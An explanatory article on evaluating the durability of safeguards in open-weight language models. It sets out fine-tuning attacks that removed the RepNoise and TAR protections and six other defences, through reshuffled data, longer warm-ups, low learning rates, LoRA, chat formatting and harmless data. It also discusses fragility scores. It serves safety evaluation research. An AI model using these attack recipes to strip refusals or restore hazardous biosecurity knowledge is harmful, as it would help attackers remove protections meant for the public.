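# Judging how durable AI safeguards are: fragility scores from weights and activations versus fine-tuning attacks

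## What a durable safeguard is and two ways to test for one

A safeguard is training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests or leaves it without hazardous knowledge. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and further training can undo the safeguard. A safeguard's durability is the effort needed to remove it.

Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and suspend accounts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that these protections no longer apply once people run their own copies, which leaves only the safeguards built into the weights. They call a safeguard durable if changing the weights either cannot remove it or can do so only with significantly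 more difficulty. Durability is therefore a matter of degree and has to be measured. An evaluator can attack the model by further training and see how soon the safeguard fails, or can compute a score from the model as released and hope that it predicts the result of an attack.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The activations change with each prompt, while the weights stay the same. Anyone with a copy of the model can read both.

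Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small dataset, usually of prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the original weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ is the standing instructions that precede it, and $a_i$ is the desired response. The sum shrinks as the model gives those responses a higher probability. The formula is the same whether or not the responses are harmful, so the procedure that turns a general model into a tax adviser will, with different examples, turn a refusing model into a compliant one.

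Each training step computes the gradient $g_t$ (the direction in which the error grows fastest) on a batch of examples and moves the weights a little the other way, in the simplest case by $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A short attack barely moves the model if the learning rate is too low, and can wreck the model's general ability along with its safeguard if the rate is too high. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate from near zero to its full value. With a linear warm-up of 100 steps, the tenth step uses a tenth of the full learning rate. Training also involves chance, because most trainers shuffle the examples, and a different random seed gives a different order.

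Full-parameter training can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It needs far less memory, which makes it attractive to an attacker with one graphics card, but it limits the ways the model can change.

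An attacker can choose all of these settings. When Qi and colleagues reran attacks on TAR and RepNoise, two safeguards reported as tamper-resistant, they found that shuffling the data or slightly changing the training configuration could make the defences much weaker.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Most safeguards work by making the model refuse harmful requests. Developers show the model such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it reliably declines. The model still has the knowledge it would need to answer. The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call attack success rate. It is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely, as decided by a judge, usually another language model.

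$$\text{harmful-compliance rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers judged unsafe}}{\text{number of harmful requests}}$$

One widely used set of test requests, now known as HEx-PHI, comes from a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. It has 30 requests in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 judged each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and only answers graded 5 counted towards the rate. Other studies use different prompts and judges, and some use a graded score instead of a yes or no, so two models with a rate of 40% in different papers may not be equally unsafe.

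Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The standard test for it is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so publishing them does little harm. The first release had 4,157 questions; the version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has roughly 3,700. Each question has four options, and the evaluator takes the one the model rates most probable. Guessing therefore gives 25%, and successful unlearning should bring accuracy down to about that level without hurting other subjects. Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their usual values while holding them steady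 on ordinary text. It cut the biology accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was merely hidden. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered little of it, and an automated search for jailbreaking text failed after 2,500 steps on questions where it had succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50. These checks suit a model behind a company's interface, the setting Li and colleagues mainly had in mind, but they don't directly test durability because they leave the weights unchanged. Qi, Wei and colleagues later observed that methods presented as unlearning often leave the information in an easily recoverable form, and that WMDP accuracy is sometimes a poor guide to whether a model has lost the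 knowledge.

### Identical answers, different durability

An experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that testing a model on harmful requests, however many, can't show how durable its refusals are. The researchers gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, extra refusal training, one with 256 safety examples and the other with about 10,000. Both versions complied with 0% of the HEx-PHI requests. The researchers then trained each version on the same 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, which works out to 25 full-parameter steps. Compliance rose to 85.7% in the version with 256 safety examples and to 59.6% in the other, averaged over two random seeds.

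Two models that both score 0% cannot be ranked by that score, and testing more prompts would only make the zero more certain. The rate before training can even rank models in the wrong order. In the same experiments, Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 7.3% of requests at the start and 63.6% after the harmless training. Its two extra-safe versions started at 0% but ended higher, at 72.4% and 67.5%.

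A model's answers depend on its current weights, while the success of a fine-tuning attack depends on how those answers change as the weights change. Two models can give the same answer to every prompt and still have different gradients. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) distinguish in this way between what a released model reveals and how it behaves under training.

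The Llama figures need careful interpretation because full-parameter training also damaged general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 66.5% to 52.5% in the version with 256 safety examples and from 63.1% to 47.2% in the other. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same 100 examples, MMLU accuracy held up and compliance reached only 24.5% and 11.0%. The two models ranked in the same order under both methods, but the size of the effect changed, so a durability figure always applies to a specific combination of model and attack.

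### What an attack test measures

Rosati and colleagues turn this into a definition. An attack $A$ is a full recipe: which weights may move, the optimiser, the rule for the step size and any random sampling. Their measure of effort is the number of training steps until the expected error on the attacker's dataset falls to a chosen threshold. In experiments, a compliance rate or a test accuracy can take the place of that error. Write $T(\theta; A)$ for the number of steps attack $A$ needs to succeed against the released weights $\theta$, and call it infinite if the attack never succeeds. The durability of the model against an attack family $\mathcal{F}$ is the effort of the best attack in it:

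$$T_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in \mathcal{F}} T(\theta; A)$$

Nobody can run every attack in a realistic family. An evaluator runs some of them, $A_1$ to $A_k$, and reports the cheapest success, and since the best attack may be one that nobody tried,

$$T_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta) \le \min_{i} T(\theta; A_i).$$

An attack test thus gives an upper bound on the effort needed to break a safeguard. For example, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that fine-tuning undid the refusals of a small model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, within 10 steps and brought harmfulness above 70%. Another recipe may need only four steps. Failed attacks are less informative. If every attack tried runs for 1,000 steps without success, an attack with an untried learning rate might still succeed in 50. Ruling that out requires a certificate, which is a proved lower bound that covers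 the whole family of attacks.

The definition of a successful attack matters as much as the number of steps it takes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for attacking open-weight models, counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Without that limit, one model became maximally compliant by the paper's measure, but its accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, making it of doubtful use to a criminal. In the full-parameter runs described above, Llama lost about a fifth to a quarter of its original MMLU accuracy. Those runs would probably not count as successful under a similar rule, though the comparison is loose because *TamperBench* uses a harder version of MMLU.

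### Accidents, adversaries and the rating of safes

People remove safeguards both on purpose and by mistake. Qi and colleagues documented both in 2023. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 US cents through OpenAI's service, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on popular harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. A business that adapts a model to answer customers' questions can therefore lose the safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

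A claim about such accidents is naturally an average-case claim about how much safety a model typically loses across the datasets and settings that ordinary users choose. A claim about deliberate removal has to be worst-case, because an adversary picks the recipe that works. Qi, Wei and colleagues take this distinction from *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). If one attempt in forty breaks a model, the average hardly changes, but the worst-case claim is false. A model's safety after ordinary adaptation is therefore little evidence that it would withstand an attack. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct without added defences, Hossain and colleagues found an average harmfulness score of 0.35 out of 1 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks, even though they searched for the most damaging settings in both cases.

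No worst-case claim can cover everything an attacker might do to a model's weights, so a credible one states its limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues offer the burglary rating of safes as a model. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert attacker with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating also limits where the attacker may strike. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) specifies attacks on the door and front face for class TL-15, and a safe needs the separate class TL-15X6 before the rating covers the rest of the body. Gun safes fall under another standard. According to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, its lowest level requires a safe to withstand one technician with common hand tools for five minutes.

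The minutes correspond to an attack budget (steps, data, computing power, number of attempts) and the tools to an attack family. A similar claim for a language model might be that full-parameter fine-tuning on a named biology corpus did not raise WMDP biology accuracy above 35%, with learning rates between two stated values, warm-up of up to 100 steps, and at most 1,000 steps and 40 attempts. This claim does not cover LoRA or pruning, which deletes weights instead of retraining them. In one respect, the comparison makes the model look safer than it is. A burglar has to worry about noise and the night watchman, but someone who has downloaded a model can work on it in private for months, start again from a fresh copy after each failure, and share the result once an attempt succeeds.

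### Fragility scores and their appeal

Proper attack tests take a lot of compute. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each of nine attacks on every model, or 360 trials per model and 7,560 for the 21 models in their main comparison. Each successful trial also leaves a working harmful model on the evaluator's disk.

A fragility score avoids the attack altogether. It is a function

$$s = F(\theta, \theta_0, D)$$

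that takes the released weights $\theta$ and returns a single number. Some scores also need the base model $\theta_0$, the version from before safety training, or a small calibration set $D$ of prompts on which to record activations. The score in Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, uses all three: it compares the activations of a released model and its base model on 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions, and a high value is meant to indicate fragility. Other scores run the opposite way, with high values for robust models, so the direction has to be stated each time.

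Scoring fragility from activations has practical advantages. Recording activations on a thousand prompts takes much less work than hundreds of training runs, so a developer could score every intermediate version of a model while there is still time to adjust the training. The calculation is also repeatable if the prompts and their formatting are fixed, whereas the outcome of an attack can vary with the random seed. Scoring also doesn't require training on harmful answers. Lee and colleagues' method uses harmful requests, but only as input.

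A fragility score is hard to interpret without attack data. An attack test measures how many fine-tuning steps it takes to break a safeguard, or how often the model complies with harmful requests after the attack. A fragility score of 12 doesn't correspond to any particular number of steps until someone has attacked a range of models and found that those with higher scores break sooner. Any flaws in those attacks also make the score a less reliable guide to durability.

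## Repeat attacks on two safeguards reported to be tamper-resistant

In 2024, two research groups each published a method for making safeguards survive fine-tuning: RepNoise (representation noising) and TAR (tampering attack resistance). Both groups released protected models and reported that these withstood attacks that quickly undo ordinary safeguards. Both safeguards later failed in repeat attacks by Qi and colleagues, who contacted both groups to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

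A fragility score fitted to the 2024 attack results would have rated both models as robust.

### How RepNoise works

Domenic Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model to answer harmful questions. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model that already refuses such questions, and trained it further to minimise a sum of three terms, which Qi and colleagues write as

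$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the model's prediction error on ordinary text, so lowering it preserves general ability. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the error on harmful questions and answers, and the minus sign means training raises this error. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$, which gives the method its name, measures how much the activations on harmful text differ from random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and training lowers it at every layer. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

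Ordinary refusal training leaves much of the model's processing of a harmful question intact, whereas RepNoise scrambles that processing. If the activations no longer carry usable information about the subject, an attacker should have to teach the model that subject again, which should take much more training than removing refusals.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues built TAR mainly to prevent relearning, the return of hazardous knowledge after unlearning (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two stages.

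The first stage, Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) and trains the model to align its activations on hazardous text with those vectors while still predicting other text well. This lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to 27.3%, close to random guessing. Random Mapping alone was not durable, since fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy back to 59.4% on average.

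The other stage trains the model against simulated attacks. It runs for 750 rounds, and each round has four parts:

1. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, it measures how uncertain the copy's predictions are on hazardous text that the simulated attack did not use.
3. It works out a change to the original weights that should leave the attacked copy more uncertain.
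4. It combines this with a change that keeps predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were, and updates the original model.

In symbols, with $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, the procedure looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

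where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy is uncertain. Tracing exactly how 64 training steps depend on the starting weights would cost too much, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat each simulated attack as a fixed shift, $A(\theta) = \theta + \delta$. The gradient at the attacked weights then applies unchanged to the original ones.

Tamirisa and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the model gives equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. An earlier approach had maximised the attacker's prediction error. They found that the error then rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but soon fell again, so the attacker recovered. When they maximised entropy instead, the error stayed high throughout the simulated attacks.

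All the simulated biosecurity attacks used full-parameter training with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ or $4\times10^{-5}$ and no warm-up. TAR therefore optimised the model against a narrow range of attacks.

### The claims of 2024

RepNoise's designers fine-tuned their protected model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and it still refused more than 90% of the test questions. Their main results covered learning rates from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $8\times10^{-5}$. According to Qi and colleagues, the designers acknowledged that higher learning rates could break the safeguard, and they made no claim about other ways of editing weights, such as pruning.

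Tamirisa and colleagues ran 28 attacks on the biosecurity version of TAR, two lasting 5,000 steps and the rest 1,000. After the attacks, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions averaged 31.3%, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 57.7% for a model treated with the unlearning method of Li and colleagues. The chemical version resisted 23 of 24 attacks, and the cybersecurity version resisted 21 of 24. The safeguard also reduced accuracy on the other subjects in MMLU from 67.3% to 54.9%.

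The abstract said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but the body of the paper said that TAR was not yet robust to LoRA.

The same paper gave early evidence that RepNoise might be fragile. After five attacks that used 541 conversations with harmful answers, the RepNoise model had an average harmful-compliance rate of 74.5%, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison is rough because the two models have different origins, but RepNoise showed no obvious benefit under attacks that its designers had not chosen. TAR's own version for refusals had a somewhat lower rate of 63.9%.

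### Shuffling the training examples

RepNoise's original test code did not shuffle the training data and always chose the model's most probable next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reused the released model, code and settings but turned on shuffling, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range of these runs. But at learning rates of $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

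They did the same with three of the original attacks on TAR. The model started at about 25% accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely, and the third had brought accuracy back to about 45%. With five seeds per attack, the best run of each brought accuracy above 60%.

TAR's test code specified a random data order, but a software library could silently replace it with a fixed order or a default seed. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem in the conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that it had made the data orders in their original tests a subset of those in TAR's training, so the tests partly measured resistance to attacks that had already appeared in training.

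If an attack works three times in ten, someone who tries it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. Five failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety, because at the 95% confidence level they are compatible with an attack that works 45% of the time.

### A standard trainer

Both groups had written their own fine-tuning code. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the widely used trainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software. With this trainer, attacks on both RepNoise and TAR became more reliable, and the model protected by RepNoise was as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

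For RepNoise, a mistake in the original attack code partly explains the difference. The code scored the model on every token of each training example, including the question and the padding, which is filler that brings short examples up to a common length. The attack therefore spent some of its training on predicting filler instead of harmful answers. The replacement code scored only the answers.

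The new test also sampled the model's answers at random, whereas the original always took the most probable word, which could have changed the harmfulness scores slightly. Qi and colleagues found a further flaw in the original data, where 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either the safeguard or the attack, because the model was trained on those questions both to scramble the material and to relearn it. Qi and colleagues left the overlap in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with the published ones.

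### A longer warm-up

One of the original attacks on TAR raised the learning rate over 30 warm-up steps and then held it constant. It sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues extended the warm-up to 100 steps and let the rate decline afterwards along a cosine curve. For a run of 1,000 steps, the usual form of this schedule is

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{100} & t \le 100 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\dfrac{\pi(t-100)}{900}\right) & t > 100 \end{cases}$$

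The new attack used the same peak learning rate ($2\times10^{-5}$), data, batch size and number of steps as before. It largely restored the biosecurity knowledge every time, even with TAR's own code.

The change makes the learning rate much lower at the start of training. Over the first 30 steps, the learning rates add up to 4.65 times the peak rate under the new schedule, compared with 15.5 times with a 30-step warm-up and 30 times with no warm-up. Warm-up and cosine decay are routine in fine-tuning, so an attacker would not need to know anything about TAR to choose them.

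### Why TAR resisted some attacks

Qi and colleagues found this schedule by looking at how the unsuccessful attacks failed. The attacker's training error shot up within the first few steps, as the gradients became extremely large. The researchers suspect the resulting updates were big enough to wreck the model. With the longer warm-up, most of the spike disappeared and the error fell smoothly towards zero.

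A standard approximation shows how a training step can make things worse. If $g$ is the gradient and $H$ describes the curvature of the error surface, a plain gradient step changes the error to roughly

$$L(\theta - \eta g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^{\top} H g$$

The middle term lowers the error, and the last one can raise it. Where the error surface curves sharply upwards, the last term outweighs the middle one unless the learning rate $\eta$ is small, so a step of normal size overshoots. Smaller steps can move the model out of this region, after which larger steps no longer overshoot.

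Large gradients alone probably don't explain the failures. The attacks used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size. Its first update moves each weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. An update of that size could still do damage if the error surface is sharply curved, which would also explain why a lower learning rate helps.

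The 2025 results from Tamirisa and colleagues fit this account. They reran their biosecurity attacks for 500 steps each, with three seeds per attack, and reported the averages, some of which are below. The unprotected model scores 70.5%.

| Attack on TAR | Learning rate | WMDP biosecurity accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, no warm-up | $2\times10^{-5}$ / $4\times10^{-5}$ | 25% / 25% |
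| Full-parameter, 30 warm-up steps | $2\times10^{-5}$ / $4\times10^{-5}$ | 25% / 25% |
| Full-parameter, rate that falls and restarts | $2\times10^{-5}$ / $4\times10^{-5}$ | 53% / 52% |
| Full-parameter, no warm-up | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 60% |
| Full-parameter, 30 warm-up steps | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 61% |
| LoRA, no warm-up | $2\times10^{-5}$ / $4\times10^{-5}$ | 68% / 62% |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth recovered most of the lost accuracy, with or without a warm-up. LoRA may succeed for a related reason, since one of its two added matrices normally starts at zero, which keeps its early changes to the model small. Small early changes are a harder explanation to apply to the schedule in which the rate repeatedly falls and restarts, because it begins at the full rate and still recovers about half of the questions. Lower rates later in a run may also let the attacked model recover from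 a bad start.

### What this means for scores based on gradients

A fragility score could measure the size of the gradients on harmful text without running an attack, but large gradients are ambiguous. They might indicate a fragile model, because its answers change quickly as the weights move, or a robust one, because training becomes unstable. For TAR, attacks at the usual learning rates ended at 25%, which fits the robust interpretation, but LoRA reached 68%, which fits the fragile one. All of these attacks started from the same weights, so any score computed from those weights would have been the same for each attack.

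Counting large gradients as a sign of resistance would be the more dangerous mistake, because a developer would get credit for a model that makes careless attacks fail but is still vulnerable to anyone who starts with a low learning rate.

Small gradients are also unreliable evidence that a safeguard is durable. If a safeguard makes the gradients a hundred times smaller, an attacker using plain gradient descent can raise the learning rate a hundredfold and take the same first step. AdamW makes much of this correction automatically. RepNoise's weakness at high learning rates is consistent with part of its protection coming from slowing the attacker down, but it could have other causes. Researchers studying image classifiers encountered a similar problem, known as gradient masking, years earlier.

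Gradient measurements still helped Qi and colleagues find the attack that worked. An evaluator who sees unusually large gradients in a released model has good reason to try a longer warm-up and a lower learning rate before judging it durable.

### Recovery from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also ran their attack with a 100-step warm-up on TAR's retain set, the text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, instead of on the hazardous text. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions again largely recovered. The original tests included retain-set attacks without a warm-up. In the 2025 version, these left accuracy at 24%, but they ran for only 500 steps, compared with 1,000 for Qi and colleagues, so the warm-up may not explain the whole difference.

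RepNoise's protection was even easier to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on 100 harmless examples for 25 passes, using a different set of examples in each of two experiments. One set taught the model to play an "absolutely obedient agent" that begins its answers by agreeing. The other contained everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, selected because earlier research had found that such examples weaken safeguards. Training on either set restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

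Qi and colleagues argue that if the information were gone, training on data that lacks it could not bring it back, so both safeguards must have hidden at least some of what they were supposed to remove. The argument is very strong for RepNoise, since 100 everyday instructions can't teach a model the contents of a wide range of harmful answers. It is weaker for TAR, because the retain set came from the same pool of biology text as the hazardous set, and another language model had sorted the passages by whether they concerned cellular biology. Some of the recovered accuracy could come from related facts or from passages the sorting model misplaced. The speed of recovery would help separate these explanations, because restoring hidden knowledge should take fewer training steps than learning it from scratch.

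### LoRA and the use of averages

Qi and colleagues reran one of the original full-parameter attacks on TAR, changing only the method to LoRA, and it largely broke the safeguard. This confirmed what Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported, but the two groups disagreed about how much weight the result deserved.

The 2024 headline figure was an average over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variants of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset and only two used LoRA. Such an average reveals little about the worst case. In the 2025 figures, TAR's mean accuracy after 26 attacks was 35.2%. If both LoRA attacks had failed completely, instead of reaching 68% and 62%, the mean would have been only about three percentage points lower.

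Because LoRA needs so little computing power, a durability claim that excludes it would apply to few real attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues suggested that future work could easily fix the weakness and offered some evidence. An earlier version of TAR was vulnerable to attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous data. After they added a similar attack to the simulations, accuracy following the mixed attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7% in the 2025 tests. The same fix might work for LoRA or low learning rates, but each fix covers only the kinds of attack the developer has thought to simulate.

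### A different prompt format

One of the changes needed no fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test presents each question without chat formatting, and TAR's original checkpoint scored about 25% this way. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. The model then tended to reply in free text, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify the option it had chosen. Accuracy was consistently above 45% by either method.

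Tamirisa and colleagues found the cause in their training data. The ordinary instructions they had used to preserve the model's general ability included a significant amount of the material they wanted it to forget. They cleaned the data, trained new models with the same method, and released a corrected biosecurity checkpoint. Qi and colleagues tested it and found that the chat format no longer raised its accuracy. They also used this checkpoint for the fine-tuning attacks described above, at the request of TAR's developers, so the data error does not explain why those attacks succeeded.

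The episode affects how an evaluator should record a model's starting point. Anyone who had tested the original checkpoint only with bare questions would have wrongly concluded that a later attack restored knowledge the model could already express. The same problem could affect a score computed from activations, since activations depend on the prompt's format as well as its content.

### Side effects

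A safeguard can appear durable because it has damaged the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR lowered MMLU accuracy and called this a modest trade-off. Qi and colleagues tested the TAR checkpoints on a wider range of tasks and found much larger losses.

| Test | Before TAR | Original TAR checkpoint | Corrected TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
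| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful compliance on HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

MMLU only requires choosing among four options, while the tests with the largest losses require written answers. The TAR models often wrote nonsense. On 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", the corrected checkpoint gave much less fluent answers than the original. Removing the contaminated data made the model less likely to reveal hazardous knowledge but also worse at discussing ordinary biology.

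TAR also weakened the model's existing refusals. After the biosecurity training, the corrected checkpoint complied with 18.8% of the HEx-PHI requests, up from 4.3%. The cause is probably the same as when ordinary fine-tuning accidentally makes a model less safe. A developer who measured only biosecurity knowledge would have missed the increase in compliance.

Tamirisa and colleagues note that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's accuracy on ordinary subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to keep the model useful. This is fair for a single attempt, but the attacker can start again from the original download at a lower learning rate. A hazardous-knowledge score near 25% after an attack may mean only that the attack broke the model, so an evaluator has to check general ability before counting the score as evidence of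 resistance.

According to Tamirisa and colleagues, ordinary users could suffer too, because a business whose training data happened to include some of the restricted material could end up with a poor model. Clean data did not cause this problem in their tests. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions by five points, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, the same low rate at which attacks with hazardous text brought biosecurity accuracy back to about 60%.

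### The revised claim for TAR

The 2025 version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands, and its 26 biosecurity attacks each ran for 500 steps. After correcting the shuffling mistake, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the attacker's error stayed high for about 500 steps regardless of the order of the data. After that, the results varied from run to run.

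TAR still had an effect. Under the same 26 attacks, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues averaged 64.9%, nearly 30 points above TAR. An attacker who copied a common recipe without adjusting it would often have ended up with a broken model. Qi and colleagues also credit both defences as early efforts that may make some attacks harder. They tested only the released models from two methods, so their results don't show how other defences would fare. Later researchers have tested several of these with wider sets of attacks.

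Qi and colleagues varied the seed and the warm-up in runs of 1,000 steps. These runs refute the original claim about thousands of steps but do not directly contradict the revised claim. The strongest evidence against the revised claim comes from TAR's own developers, whose LoRA and low-learning-rate attacks all reached at least 60% within 500 steps. If an evaluator counts 60% as a successful attack and allows LoRA, TAR's durability is at most 500 steps.

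## Longer attacks, wider attack suites and what they leave untested

Qi and colleagues defeated RepNoise and TAR mostly by changing the details of existing attacks. Someone who has downloaded a model can also train for longer without changing those details, or try many kinds of attack and keep the one that works best.

### Training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against fine-tuning and argue that each protects a model only against a limited attacker. Many of them train the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations shift a little. In symbols, they look for

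$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\,\lambda\,C(\theta) + \max_{s \in S} R(\theta+s)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well, $C$ is the model's error on ordinary tasks, the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts, and $S$ is the set of shifts the developer chose to cover. The formula does not constrain the model's behaviour outside $S$, and an attacker who keeps training can eventually push the model beyond that set. Other defences simulate an attack, as TAR does, often with a single training step.

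The researchers tested six of the fifteen:

| Defence | What its training does |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Teaches refusals while disturbing the model's activations |
| VAA | Teaches refusals while disturbing the weights, with more emphasis on examples that harmful training tends to erase |
| SAM-unlearning | Unlearns harmful answers while disturbing the weights |
| Booster | Limits how much one simulated harmful step improves the model's harmful answers |
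| CTRAP | Makes the model produce a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue after one simulated harmful step |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that undoing the habit damages the model's ability to follow instructions |

They applied each defence to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then attacked every defended model with LoRA, using 9,000 harmful requests and answers from the public BeaverTails dataset. Each attack made three passes through the data, for a total of 3,375 steps. The learning rate rose for 337 steps and then declined along a cosine curve. They used three peak rates ($10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$), for 72 runs in all, and ran the same attacks on the undefended models for comparison.

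The researchers saved 21 checkpoints from each run and collected each checkpoint's answers to 1,000 harmful requests that the attack had not used. A judge model trained for the StrongREJECT grading scheme scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful purpose. The researchers also measured general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release. Harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. In one case, the attack also repaired damage from the defence: at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 protected by Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

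Most of these attacks didn't need their full length. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data (1,125 steps), at about the same point in training as in the undefended model, which suggests that the defences did little to delay the attacks. An attacker might need even fewer steps, because the early checkpoints fall within the warm-up. At step 104, for instance, the learning rate was still less than a third of its peak, and an attacker planning a short run would raise it faster.

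VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But the defence had cut Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and at the highest learning rate the attack lowered it further, to 0.378. Since the judge gives higher scores to useful answers, some of VAA's apparent success could come from making Zephyr less capable.

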